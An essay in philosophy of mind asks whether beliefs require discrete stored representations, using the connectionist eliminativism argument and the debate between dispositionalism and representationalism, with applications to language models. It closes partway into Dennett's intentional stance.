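# Belief as disposition or real pattern: why neural network architecture might not matter, and what follows for language models

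## The challenge that neural networks pose to belief

In philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has toward anything she takes to be true. It can be trivial, and she can hold it without thinking about it, as nearly everyone believes that they have a head. Many philosophers think that having a belief means having the right kind of representation stored in the mind. Others think it means tending to act, reason and feel in certain ways, or showing a certain pattern in behaviour, whatever the underlying mechanism. Artificial neural networks make this disagreement more pressing because they can answer questions about the world even though no engineer wrote the answers in as separate entries. If beliefs are stored items, such a network may have none, and people may have none either if the human brain works in the same way. But the way information is stored may not matter at all if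 beliefs are tendencies or patterns.

### Predicting people by what they believe and want

A woman sees a dark sky and takes her umbrella. Her neighbour would explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. Different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. The woman believes that it will rain, a farmer hopes that it will, and someone with a wedding to hold fears that it will.

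The neighbour could also have used a rule to predict the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* states it roughly as follows: someone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. The prediction depends on both the desire and the belief. If the woman had the same belief about rain but liked getting wet, or believed the umbrella was torn, the prediction would change. So people constantly predict one another from whole sets of beliefs and desires, without any knowledge of brains.

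Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, or common-sense psychology. Many of them regard it as a rough theory that children pick up without lessons, in which beliefs and desires are unobserved causes of observed behaviour. Eliminativism is the view that this theory is so badly wrong that there are no beliefs or desires, because nothing in the brain corresponds to those terms. Its classic defence is Churchland's (1981) *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. Eliminativists can allow that talk of belief remains convenient, much as people still say that the sun goes down. They compare beliefs to demons, which medicine once used to explain strange behaviour. Medicine now explains that behaviour by schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome, and nothing in the newer account can be identified with demons. Physicists also changed their theory of light a great deal,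 but they identified light with electromagnetic radiation instead of concluding that it did not exist.

### How a network stores what it has learned

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. During training, the network is shown examples, and its weights are adjusted slightly each time to reduce the error in its output. Each example changes many weights, and thousands of other examples change those same weights again. The usual result is distributed storage, in which the information about any one fact is spread over many weights and each weight carries a little information about many facts. In a database, by contrast, a clerk can delete one customer's row without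 changing the others.

A language model is a very large network of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the usual training process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, then train it further on examples of good conversation and on human rankings of its answers. After that the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and talking to the model does not alter them. The contents of the context window vary between conversations. This window is the limited stretch of text that the network takes as input, and it holds the user's messages, any instructions and whatever the model has already produced. From this text the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, appends it to the text,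 and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on different runs, although its weights have not changed.

### The argument from networks to eliminativism

Philosophers drew an alarming conclusion from distributed storage decades before language models of this kind existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) considered connectionism, the programme in cognitive science that models the mind with neural networks. They began with an assumption people make when they talk about beliefs, that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states, each with its own causal role. They called this assumption propositional modularity.

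Ramsey and his co-authors give an example for each of the three parts of this definition. Functional discreteness means that one can gain or lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) grants the general idea but notes that whoever loses a belief also loses its immediate consequences. Semantic interpretability means that a belief is about something, and that what it is about explains what it does. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. The example of causal role involves Inspector Clouseau, whose suspect, a butler, says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that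 the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he reached this conclusion from what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both, and one of these beliefs may have played no part.

Some connectionist models fit this picture well enough, because their builders assign one unit to dogs and another to fur. The argument concerns networks that meet three conditions: their storage is widely distributed, their inner units have no natural reading as symbols for anything (the literature calls this "subsymbolic"), and their builders offer them as accounts of psychology itself. A network that merely implemented a more traditional system of stored sentences would raise no difficulty for belief.

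Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what such a model is like. It has sixteen input units, one output unit, and four hidden units between them. They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. They trained the network on ten true propositions (such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "Cats have fins") until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

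No part of the network stores "Dogs have fur", and the coding shows why. The seventh digit, for instance, is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats and fish, so a weight leading from that input unit affects all six propositions about dogs, including the false ones about scales and fins. The four weights from the hidden units to the output affect all sixteen propositions. Adjusting a weight to strengthen the answer about dogs' fur would therefore disturb other answers too. The authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition played a part in a given computation, as one can ask whether a particular belief played a part in Clouseau's reasoning about the train.

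They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a system of stored sentences one could point to the extra sentence. Between A and B there are many small differences, spread all over, and none of them is the added item. The comparison also yields a second argument. Common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a respect that matters for prediction. Network A, Network B and countless other possible networks all carry that information, yet in the vocabulary of weights and units they have nothing in common that would mark them off as a kind. (They do all give a high output for "Dogs have fur". That is a fact about what they do, and a good deal turns on whether such facts are enough.)

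The argument as a whole runs:

1. If there are beliefs, they have propositional modularity.
2. Human memory, described at the level of psychology, is a network with widely distributed, subsymbolic storage.
3. A network of that sort contains nothing that has propositional modularity.
4. Therefore there are no beliefs.

The authors defend only the conditional claim that if models of this sort are right about human memory, then eliminativism is right too. They thought it was too early to tell whether the models would succeed. Their argument therefore isn't undermined by the complaint that a network with four hidden units is a toy. A reader who finds eliminativism absurd can also accept the conditional and conclude that human memory is not such a network. The authors expected critics of connectionism to be quite pleased with the argument for this reason.

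The claim that such networks contain nothing modular is less secure than their example suggests. They conceded that a network might encode propositions discretely in some way nobody had yet noticed, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine the argument, though they put the burden of proof on whoever thinks it exists. Researchers now have tools for looking. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from a language model's internal activity impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The erased information had a definite content and affected the model's behavior. Grammatical number is very different from the belief that dogs have fur, so the experiments don't show that the model has beliefs, but they do show that we can't assume everything inside a system is uninterpretable just because it is a neural network.

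If the argument is applied to a language model instead of human memory, it follows that the model has no beliefs. Many people who would find that conclusion absurd about themselves find it natural about a machine. But both versions rely on the same premise, that beliefs must have propositional modularity. Anyone who uses this premise to deny that language models have beliefs would have to accept that people have none either if neuroscience found that human memory stores information in the same way.

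### The premise about what belief is

Even if ordinary people think of beliefs as discrete inner items, the absence of such items would not by itself show that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that the planets were unreal. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the planets from phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and they call it a judgment call. They quote the philosopher William Lycan, who would give up large parts of the common-sense account of belief and still hold that the word had picked out something real. Ramsey and colleagues find this too generous, since the same reasoning would allow one to say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Their argument therefore works only if discreteness is essential to belief, and not just part of how people picture it.

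The obvious source of that premise is representationalism, the view that believing P requires an inner representation with the content P that plays the right causal role. On this view, when someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, she stores a representation of that fact in memory. Days later, while watching a film about molluscs, she retrieves it, and this causes her to mention the fact to her daughter. The representation has to be available for reasoning and planning, which philosophers describe figuratively as being in the "belief box". Jerry Fodor held that such representations are sentences in an inner language of thought. Most representationalists also allow that a person may believe things she has not stored, if she can quickly derive them from things she has stored. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes representationalism as probably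 the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy.

Yet representationalism alone is not enough for the eliminativist's argument. Some representationalists think that inner representations are more like maps than sentences, and others think that a pattern spread over a whole network can be a representation. Egan objects that Ramsey and his co-authors assume, without argument, that a representation must be a separate part of the network to cause anything. Without that assumption, the fact that Network A has no separate part for each proposition does not show that no single proposition's representation causes anything. Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour but denies that common sense has any view about how those causes are built.

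Two other families of theory go further and do not make inner representation part of what believing is. According to dispositionalism, to believe that it will rain is to have a suitable profile of dispositions, such as tending to take an umbrella. According to interpretivism, a system believes that it will rain if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes that belief to it. Both can allow that representations help to explain why people behave as believers do. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, suspects that describing the brain as storing and retrieving sentences about beer in the fridge greatly simplifies what the brain does. If he is right, his own account of belief is unaffected.

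Ramsey and his co-authors considered a reply that appeals to dispositions, and their reason for rejecting it shows how much their argument depends on propositional modularity. Critics had suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is Network A's standing disposition to enter a certain pattern of activity when it receives that proposition as input. Ramsey and his co-authors answered that such dispositions last long enough to be beliefs but cannot be separated from one another, so one can never say that one was active while another was idle. This is a good answer to a critic who accepts propositional modularity. A dispositionalist does not accept it, so to her the answer assumes what is in dispute. She is also talking about a whole person's tendencies to act, infer and feel, not a network's tendency to enter an internal state. She still has to explain the Clouseau case, because it is hard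 to believe that there is no difference between inferring something from the belief about the hotel and inferring it from the belief about the train.

So the argument from distributed storage to the absence of belief depends on a claim about what belief is, which dispositionalists and interpretivists deny. They may be right, or they may be saving belief only by changing what the word means. Their denial may also prove too much. If storage is irrelevant to whether people have beliefs, it seems equally irrelevant to whether a language model has them, and a model that behaves in the right way might then have beliefs whatever is going on inside it.

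## Belief as a profile of dispositions

If believing is tending to act, think and feel in certain ways, a dispositionalist has to explain what these tendencies are and how a person can have them without showing them.

### Dispositions and masking

Salt is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, says that an object has a disposition if it will enter, or is likely to enter, a state S when some condition C holds. The event that brings about C is the trigger, and entering S is the manifestation. People have dispositions too. Carlos may be disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start, even if the car starts today.

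A trigger does not always produce the manifestation. A thin glass packed in straw may survive a fall. The glass is still fragile, but the straw prevents its fragility from showing, which philosophers call masking. Claims about dispositions therefore come with the qualification "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. Many other useful generalizations do too. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a snowstorm has blocked the freeways.

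The "other things being equal" clause matters a great deal for belief. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will, other things being equal, offer some to a thirsty guest. If he is stingy, he may keep quiet or even deny having any, but he still believes it is there. The same is true if he has blacked out, or if speaking would set off a bomb. But if Joe understands the guest's question, has no wish to lie, is under no outside pressure, and still says he has no beer, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realize it is there. The stingy Joe will go to the fridge as soon as the guest leaves, while the ignorant Joe can be expected to go on acting as though he had no beer.

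Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state a rule that separates excused failures from real ones. One could say that a failure is excused when it is contained and leaves the rest of the pattern intact, but he thinks this only spells out what "other things being equal" already meant. The lack of a rule leaves less room to explain away behaviour than it may seem, because an excuse implies further behaviour that can be checked. If stinginess explains Joe's silence, he should drink the beer when he is alone, and if he never does, the excuse was probably wrong.

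### From Ryle to the liberal account

The modern history of the view starts with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle's example is a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She says so without hesitation, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Ryle was attacking the idea of the mind as a ghost inside the bodily machine, and readers usually class him with the behaviourists, who wanted to replace talk of the mind with talk of outward behaviour. His example, however, includes imagining disasters, which is not outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel reads him, with some admitted optimism, as a wavering early advocate of a broader view that also counts inner responses.

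Two later accounts are narrower because they define belief by what the believer would do, without treating what she would feel as a separate part of the definition. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker says that a person believes P when she is disposed to do what would generally get her what she wants, supposing that P and the rest of her beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1990 that a person believes something when, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were true.

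Defining belief in terms of action leaves little basis for attributing beliefs to creatures that cannot act. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to do anything about it. On Schwitzgebel's account, they can still count as believing it will rain, because they expect rain, feel surprised when none comes, and draw conclusions from the prospect of rain.

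He calls his version liberal because it counts three kinds of disposition equally. Joe's belief about the beer has all of them:

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to speak and act, such as saying that there is beer when someone asks, and going to the fridge when he wants one.
- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Joe is apt to say to himself "there's beer in the fridge", and to feel surprise if he opens the door and finds none.
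- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example to conclude that there is beer in the house, or to form a new desire that fits with the belief.

Some dispositions mix the kinds, as when Joe searches the fridge anxiously because the beer seems to have run out.

Nobody could list every disposition that goes with a belief, but people can extend the list to new situations because they know what would be characteristic of someone with the belief. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but she may wear them to put off a suitor. This unusual disposition is as much a part of the belief as the usual one. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a dispositional stereotype, or profile. To believe P is to match the profile for P well enough, and in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary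 or sufficient. Even a sincere feeling of assent isn't enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand.

How closely a person's dispositions must match the profile of a belief depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it for a test. She isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher wondering how the child will do on a quiz about dates can say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620. That description would mislead someone who wants to know whether she will infer that Europeans landed there. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best short description of it differs.

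### Staying on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts, a view he calls superficialism. Surface facts are the person's actual and potential behaviour and experience, together with cognitive states that are themselves understood in those terms. On his view, brain states and low-level functional architecture lie below the surface. They produce a person's dispositions but are not part of the belief itself.

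Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares beliefs with personality traits. To be extraverted is to enjoy parties, talk readily, take the lead in company and so on. Something in an extravert's brain is responsible for this, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. Some states seem to lie between traits and beliefs. A man who believes he is God's gift to women may never think of himself in those words, but he expects his advances to succeed and explains away or forgets the rebuffs. It is odd to suppose that he has a stored representation with the content "I am God's gift to women".

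Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that this man has an attitude, not a belief. In their view, a belief is a piece of information or misinformation, and what someone does with it depends on their attitudes. So the comparison with traits can't establish superficialism on its own, since critics deny that beliefs resemble traits. Schwitzgebel has three further arguments for superficialism.

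The first is an appeal to intuition. Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose interior is as different from a human's as possible. When it sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, it recoils and utters a word from its own language that it uses for things that disgust it. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its experiences and inferences fit this behaviour. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He also considers the reverse case of Andi, whose brain contains a stored sentence meaning "giraffes are born six feet tall". Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised to hear a zookeeper say otherwise. The natural verdict is that she doesn't believe the stored sentence.

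The two cases are good evidence of how people use the word "believe", but weaker evidence against representationalism. Most representationalists say that a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it plays the right causal role, and Andi's sentence plays none. Schwitzgebel anticipates this objection. He would take the widest gap a given theory allows between stored representations and dispositions, and ask whether people would do better to go by the representations or the dispositions. He expects the answer to be the dispositions, though he does not work through the existing theories to show it.

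The second argument is practical. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has the same dispositions but a different inner architecture. Suppose also that we call Trina's state "belief" and Jordan's "schmelief". Anyone buying a birthday present for either of them would need to know what the two states have in common, and would soon want a word for it. Schwitzgebel offers "lululieve". This word would be more useful for everyday purposes, and it is the only one we could safely apply to new acquaintances, since nobody has inspected their inner architecture. He concludes that "believe" meant this all along, or should have. The argument is persuasive for everyday purposes, but other purposes may need the finer distinction. For example, a neurologist who wants to know what a head injury would do to Trina and to Jordan has good reason to distinguish their states.

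His third argument answers the complaint that superficialism is unscientific. He names the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum among those who think that a proper science of belief must describe the architecture underneath. Schwitzgebel has no objection to studying that architecture, but he says the result will be a science of humans, or of mammals. A general account of belief should also be able to cover aliens and any future AI systems that are conscious, so it shouldn't depend on the details of how humans happen to work. This tells against theories that build in such details. It doesn't tell against representationalism as such, since nothing in the idea of a representation with the content P requires neurons. (The liberal account raises a separate problem about systems without experience, and for these Schwitzgebel uses the term belief*, meaning belief defined without any requirement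 of consciousness.)

### Defining beliefs and desires together

In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a problem for every account of this kind. In his example, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. So a full description of the disposition has to mention his desires and his other beliefs. A dispositionalist would define those by dispositions too, and their definitions would mention further beliefs, so the definitions seem circular.

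Schwitzgebel's early answer was that the circle is harmless unless one hopes to translate all talk of belief into other terms. He wanted only to say when a particular person has a particular belief, and for that he could take her other beliefs for granted. This works well enough for Geronimo, but it helps less with a creature whose beliefs and desires are all in question at once.

For that case he appeals to a technique that David Lewis applied to the mind in 1972. It goes back to the logician Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who wrote about Network A), and a toy example shows how it works. First, write down what common sense says about the states in question: "Seeing a dark sky tends to produce the belief that it will rain. Being cold and wet tends to produce the desire to stay dry. Someone who has both tends to take an umbrella." Then replace each mental term with a variable: "Seeing a dark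 sky tends to produce X. Being cold and wet tends to produce Y. Someone who has both X and Y tends to take an umbrella." Finally, put "there are states X and Y such that" at the front. If T stands for the whole little theory, the result in symbols is

∃X ∃Y T(X, Y).

This sentence contains no mental vocabulary. To believe that it will rain is now to be in the state that takes the place of X, and to want to stay dry is to be in the state that takes the place of Y. The two states are defined together, like the unknowns in a pair of simultaneous equations. Schwitzgebel's version keeps the terms for experience and behaviour and replaces only the cognitive terms with variables.

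The technique answers the charge of circularity in principle, but nobody has written out the real theory, which would need an enormous number of clauses. The technique also doesn't show that dispositionalism is true. Many philosophers take X and Y to be inner states that cause behaviour, while Schwitzgebel treats the cognitive terms as placeholders in a network of behaviour and experience. And if the network defines its members only together, it is doubtful that any one belief has its own profile.

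Moore and Botterill take up this last point, which they call the argument from interactive function. Their example is Socrates, who believed that the cup held enough hemlock to kill him and drank it. They divide beliefs by how they connect with desires. Some beliefs have customary effects because most people share the relevant desires, so people who believe it is raining usually take an umbrella. Others have effects that vary widely. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. A third group, which includes the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, hardly connects with most people's desires. Dispositionalists nearly always take their examples from the customary group, but Moore and Botterill say that even there the typical behaviour comes from shared customs and preferences, not from the belief itself. They compare defining a belief by its usual effects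 to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various means of transport, and treating a limp as an exception.

It is true that no one carries around a list of what people do when they believe that it is 6.30, and that people work it out from the content of the belief and what the believer wants. But Stalnaker's formula describes that procedure, and Socrates need not be an exception to it. If Socrates wanted to carry out the court's sentence, drinking from the cup would achieve this only if the cup held poison, so drinking manifested his belief that it did. The belief about Napoleon also involves more than the one disposition Moore and Botterill allow, which is to assert or affirm the sentence when one wants to be informative. Someone who has the belief would also be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking the bed where Napoleon died, and would infer that the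 plaque was a mistake. The liberal account was designed to include these phenomenal and cognitive dispositions.

Two parts of their criticism still hold. First, extraversion leads to much the same behavior in people who want very different things, and most beliefs don't, so beliefs are less like personality traits than Schwitzgebel suggests. Second, if people work out the belief's dispositional profile from its content, the dispositionalist still has to explain what makes it a belief about Napoleon. She can answer that the whole network of dispositions determines this, but she would still need a theory of content to explain how, which a list of dispositions does not provide.

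### Between believing and not believing

Sometimes a person fits one part of a profile and clearly departs from another. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful. She deplores racist standards of beauty and readily praises the looks of her black acquaintances' children. Yet she responds more strongly to white celebrities. On the beach her snap judgments favour the white bathers, and she has to work to appreciate photographs she would sincerely rank above a department store's advertisements. When she reflects, she suspects all this about herself.

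Ben is a simpler case. He gets an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. In Moore and Botterill's version, he might complain about it to his wife, plan a new route and estimate how much longer it will take. The next morning he drives toward the bridge as usual.

It would be misleading to say either that Juliet believes all races are equally beautiful or that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel's answer is "kind of", and he calls such cases in-between belief. Juliet is quite sure that the races are equally beautiful when she argues for it, but she reacts as though it were false when she looks at people. This differs from ordinary uncertainty because she isn't partially confident, as someone might be fifty per cent confident that a coin will land heads. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) explains that a momentary judgment, such as the one a person makes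 when she sincerely avows equality, can differ from her belief, which is a matter of how she is disposed to act and react in general. On his view, once someone has described all of Juliet's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

He also thinks that representationalism deals badly with such cases, because a representation seems to be either in the belief box or not. Representationalists have a good answer, which is that storing a representation is different from getting access to it, and access comes in degrees. Moore and Botterill use this to explain another of Schwitzgebel's cases, in which a woman slowly forgets the name of an old friend, Konstantin. After twenty years she may need some effort to recall it, and after forty she may only be able to pick it out from a list. They explain other cases by conflict. Antonio is sure in church that there is a higher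 power, but he won't defend religion in a debate. He may have two conflicting beliefs, each of which guides him in a different setting. Ben may have failed to retrieve his new belief while half asleep, so an old belief or a mere habit took over.

Moore and Botterill are right that these cases differ in ways that matter. Reminding Ben about the bridge will correct him at once, but reminding Juliet of her principles will not correct her. A dispositionalist can describe this difference, since it is a difference in dispositions, but a representationalist can begin to explain it. So the objection that representationalism cannot allow for in-between belief fails.

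But the representationalists disagree about Juliet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think beliefs sit in separate stores, called fragments, that can be inconsistent with each other. On their view, someone like Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, but only the egalitarian one is available when she speaks or plans. Moore and Botterill think that whatever drives her quick reactions operates below consciousness and is not the same kind of state as her conscious belief. Even with a complete account of Juliet's brain, the two pairs might disagree about which parts of it to call beliefs. Moore and Botterill also warn against treating the presence of a representation as an answer to what someone really believes, so they allow that a complete inventory of Juliet's representations might still leave open what she believes.

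### Findings about memory, inference and attitude change

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument, published in 2018, is that psychologists have discovered facts about belief that only stored representations can explain and that dispositionalism can at most restate.

Their first argument is about causation. A glass breaks because something strikes it and because of its physical structure, not merely because it is fragile. Similarly, something in Joe has to trigger his disposition to fetch beer and produce the action. If that something is a mental representation, they say, then the representation causes what people attribute to the belief. A dispositionalist who denies that beliefs cause anything has trouble explaining inference, in which believing two things leads a person to believe a third.

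Representationalists draw a second argument from a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s. People who have to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the piles are the same. A representationalist can say that the second group represents the task with two negations and has to convert each card's suit into those terms, whereas a dispositionalist can only report that people with the second belief are disposed to sort slowly.

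Something similar happens with unconscious inferences. In a 2012 experiment, subjects read a sentence of the form "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then showed them a 3 too briefly to notice, which made them quicker to respond to an 8. Showing them an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. This difference suggests that something in the subjects applied a rule to the form of the sentence, rather than merely associating the two numbers.

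Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's most elaborate evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had subjects turn knobs for a long time, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next subject that this had been fun. The subjects who received one dollar later said they had liked the task more than those who received twenty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by an unconscious conflict of beliefs. Twenty dollars was a good reason to lie, so the well-paid subjects could go on believing the task was dull. The others had apparently lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

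Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the same mechanism to explain a detail in one of Schwitzgebel's cases. Geraldine usually denies, even to herself, that her son smokes marijuana, though she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Over lunch she deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. In their explanation, the conversation activates Geraldine's two contradictory beliefs about her son, and she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Schwitzgebel describes her behaviour accurately, but his account doesn't explain it.

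These explain human behaviour better than anything a dispositionalist can offer from her theory of belief alone. But she can also accept the full account of representations, as an explanation of what gives people their dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this concedes the main point. They think a theory of what belief is should identify whatever explains belief's central features, so if representations explain inference, beliefs are relations to representations.

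That rule is not obviously correct. Molecular bonds explain why a glass is fragile, but a plastic cup with quite different bonds can be fragile too, and people have good reason to use one word for both. The dissonance findings are especially hard to turn into a definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define belief by the psychological laws that beliefs obey, and one of those laws is that evidence against a belief causes discomfort. An alien that revised its opinions without any discomfort would break this law, but it would be strange to conclude that it had no opinions. They could reply that only some of the laws, such as those about inference, are essential to belief, but they would then need a way to choose which. A dispositionalist could also add discomfort at contrary evidence to the human profile. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* Schwitzgebel allows that scientists might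 construct the profile for a belief, so he isn't limited to what people know from common sense.

Representationalists give a better account of how beliefs cause behaviour. When people say that Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, they mean more than that he tends to do such things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a trait can help to explain behaviour without being part of the mechanism, as conscientiousness helps to explain why someone has no credit card debt. If belief explains behaviour only in this way, the dispositionalist has to revise part of the common-sense view. She can still say that Joe went to the fridge because of his belief, and that his brain supplied the mechanism, but this is a weaker claim than most people think they are making.

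### Which representation, and how many?

Representationalism also has problems, and Schwitzgebel (2023) lists three in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*. The Problem of Indiscrete Belief concerns gradual changes of belief and cases like Juliet's. Representationalists can answer most of it by saying that access to stored representations comes in degrees and that one person can store conflicting representations. The other two problems are harder for them to answer.

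The Problem of Tacit Belief is one difficulty for the view that beliefs are stored representations. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and fewer than 127, and the list has no obvious stopping point. Either the mind stores a huge number of nearly redundant representations, or it stores a few and derives the rest. If it derives the rest, there must be a sharp line between what it stores and what it derives, but nothing in ordinary life marks that line. Replacing stored sentences with an inner map doesn't help much. A map showing eight planets also shows that their number is the cube root of 512, and someone who has never worked that out does not seem to believe it. Schwitzgebel says that the dispositional profiles of these beliefs overlap. Someone who believes that there are eight planets already has most of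 the dispositions that go with believing there are fewer than nine, and the fit gets worse as the descriptions get further from anything she would say herself.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments should settle this question. Deriving something usually takes longer than retrieving it, so people should be quicker to judge that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. They add that speed alone won't settle every case, since people can be slow to retrieve an old password. Schwitzgebel has the better argument here, because such an experiment might well show what the mind stores but would not show that people believe only what they store. If people took an extra fifth of a second to judge that there are fewer than 127 planets, hardly anyone would conclude that astronomers had not believed it until they were asked.

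The remaining difficulty, the Problem of Causal Specification, is to identify which representation governs a particular action or inference. When Joe walks to the fridge, he might be drawing on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in his kitchen, or that the bottles he bought on Tuesday are still cold. Representationalism implies that there is an answer, but there may be no way to find it, and the assumption that one exists may reflect too simple a picture of the mind.

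Yet the case of Inspector Clouseau and the lying butler seemed to show that there can be a fact about which belief someone used. A dispositionalist can often say what it would mean for Clouseau to have relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. If asked for his reasons, he would mention the hotel, and if told that it had reopened, he would hesitate before remembering the train. But suppose he would say and feel exactly the same things whichever belief he had used. The dispositionalist then has to say that there is no fact about which one it was. Most people would find that hard to accept about Clouseau, though they might accept it about Joe's bottles. To the extent that people ordinarily assume there must be an answer about Clouseau, Ramsey and his co-authors were right to find something like propositional modularity in common sense, and the dispositionalist has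 to correct common sense as well as interpret it.

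## Belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

Interpretivists start from an observer trying to make sense of what a believer does, whereas dispositionalists start from what the believer herself tends to do, think and feel. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of interpretivism. He asked how people predict one another so well from beliefs and desires, and what the world must be like for this to work.

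### Predicting from physics, from design and from reasons

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and predicting what it will do then requires the physical stance.

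The strategy people use on one another is the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' word for states that are about something.) It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

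For the second step, Dennett suggests ascribing to the agent a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If a man watched a friend load a gun, nobody will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But he probably doesn't know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, because he has no reason to care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly involve true beliefs. For example, someone may mistakenly believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he is right that he seems to see one a yard away. The interpreter starts with desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will secure them. The interpreter also assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers that standard as needed to account for its mistakes.

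The intentional stance seldom predicts a single action, but it rules out many. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but an observer may be confident that he won't buy utilities today.

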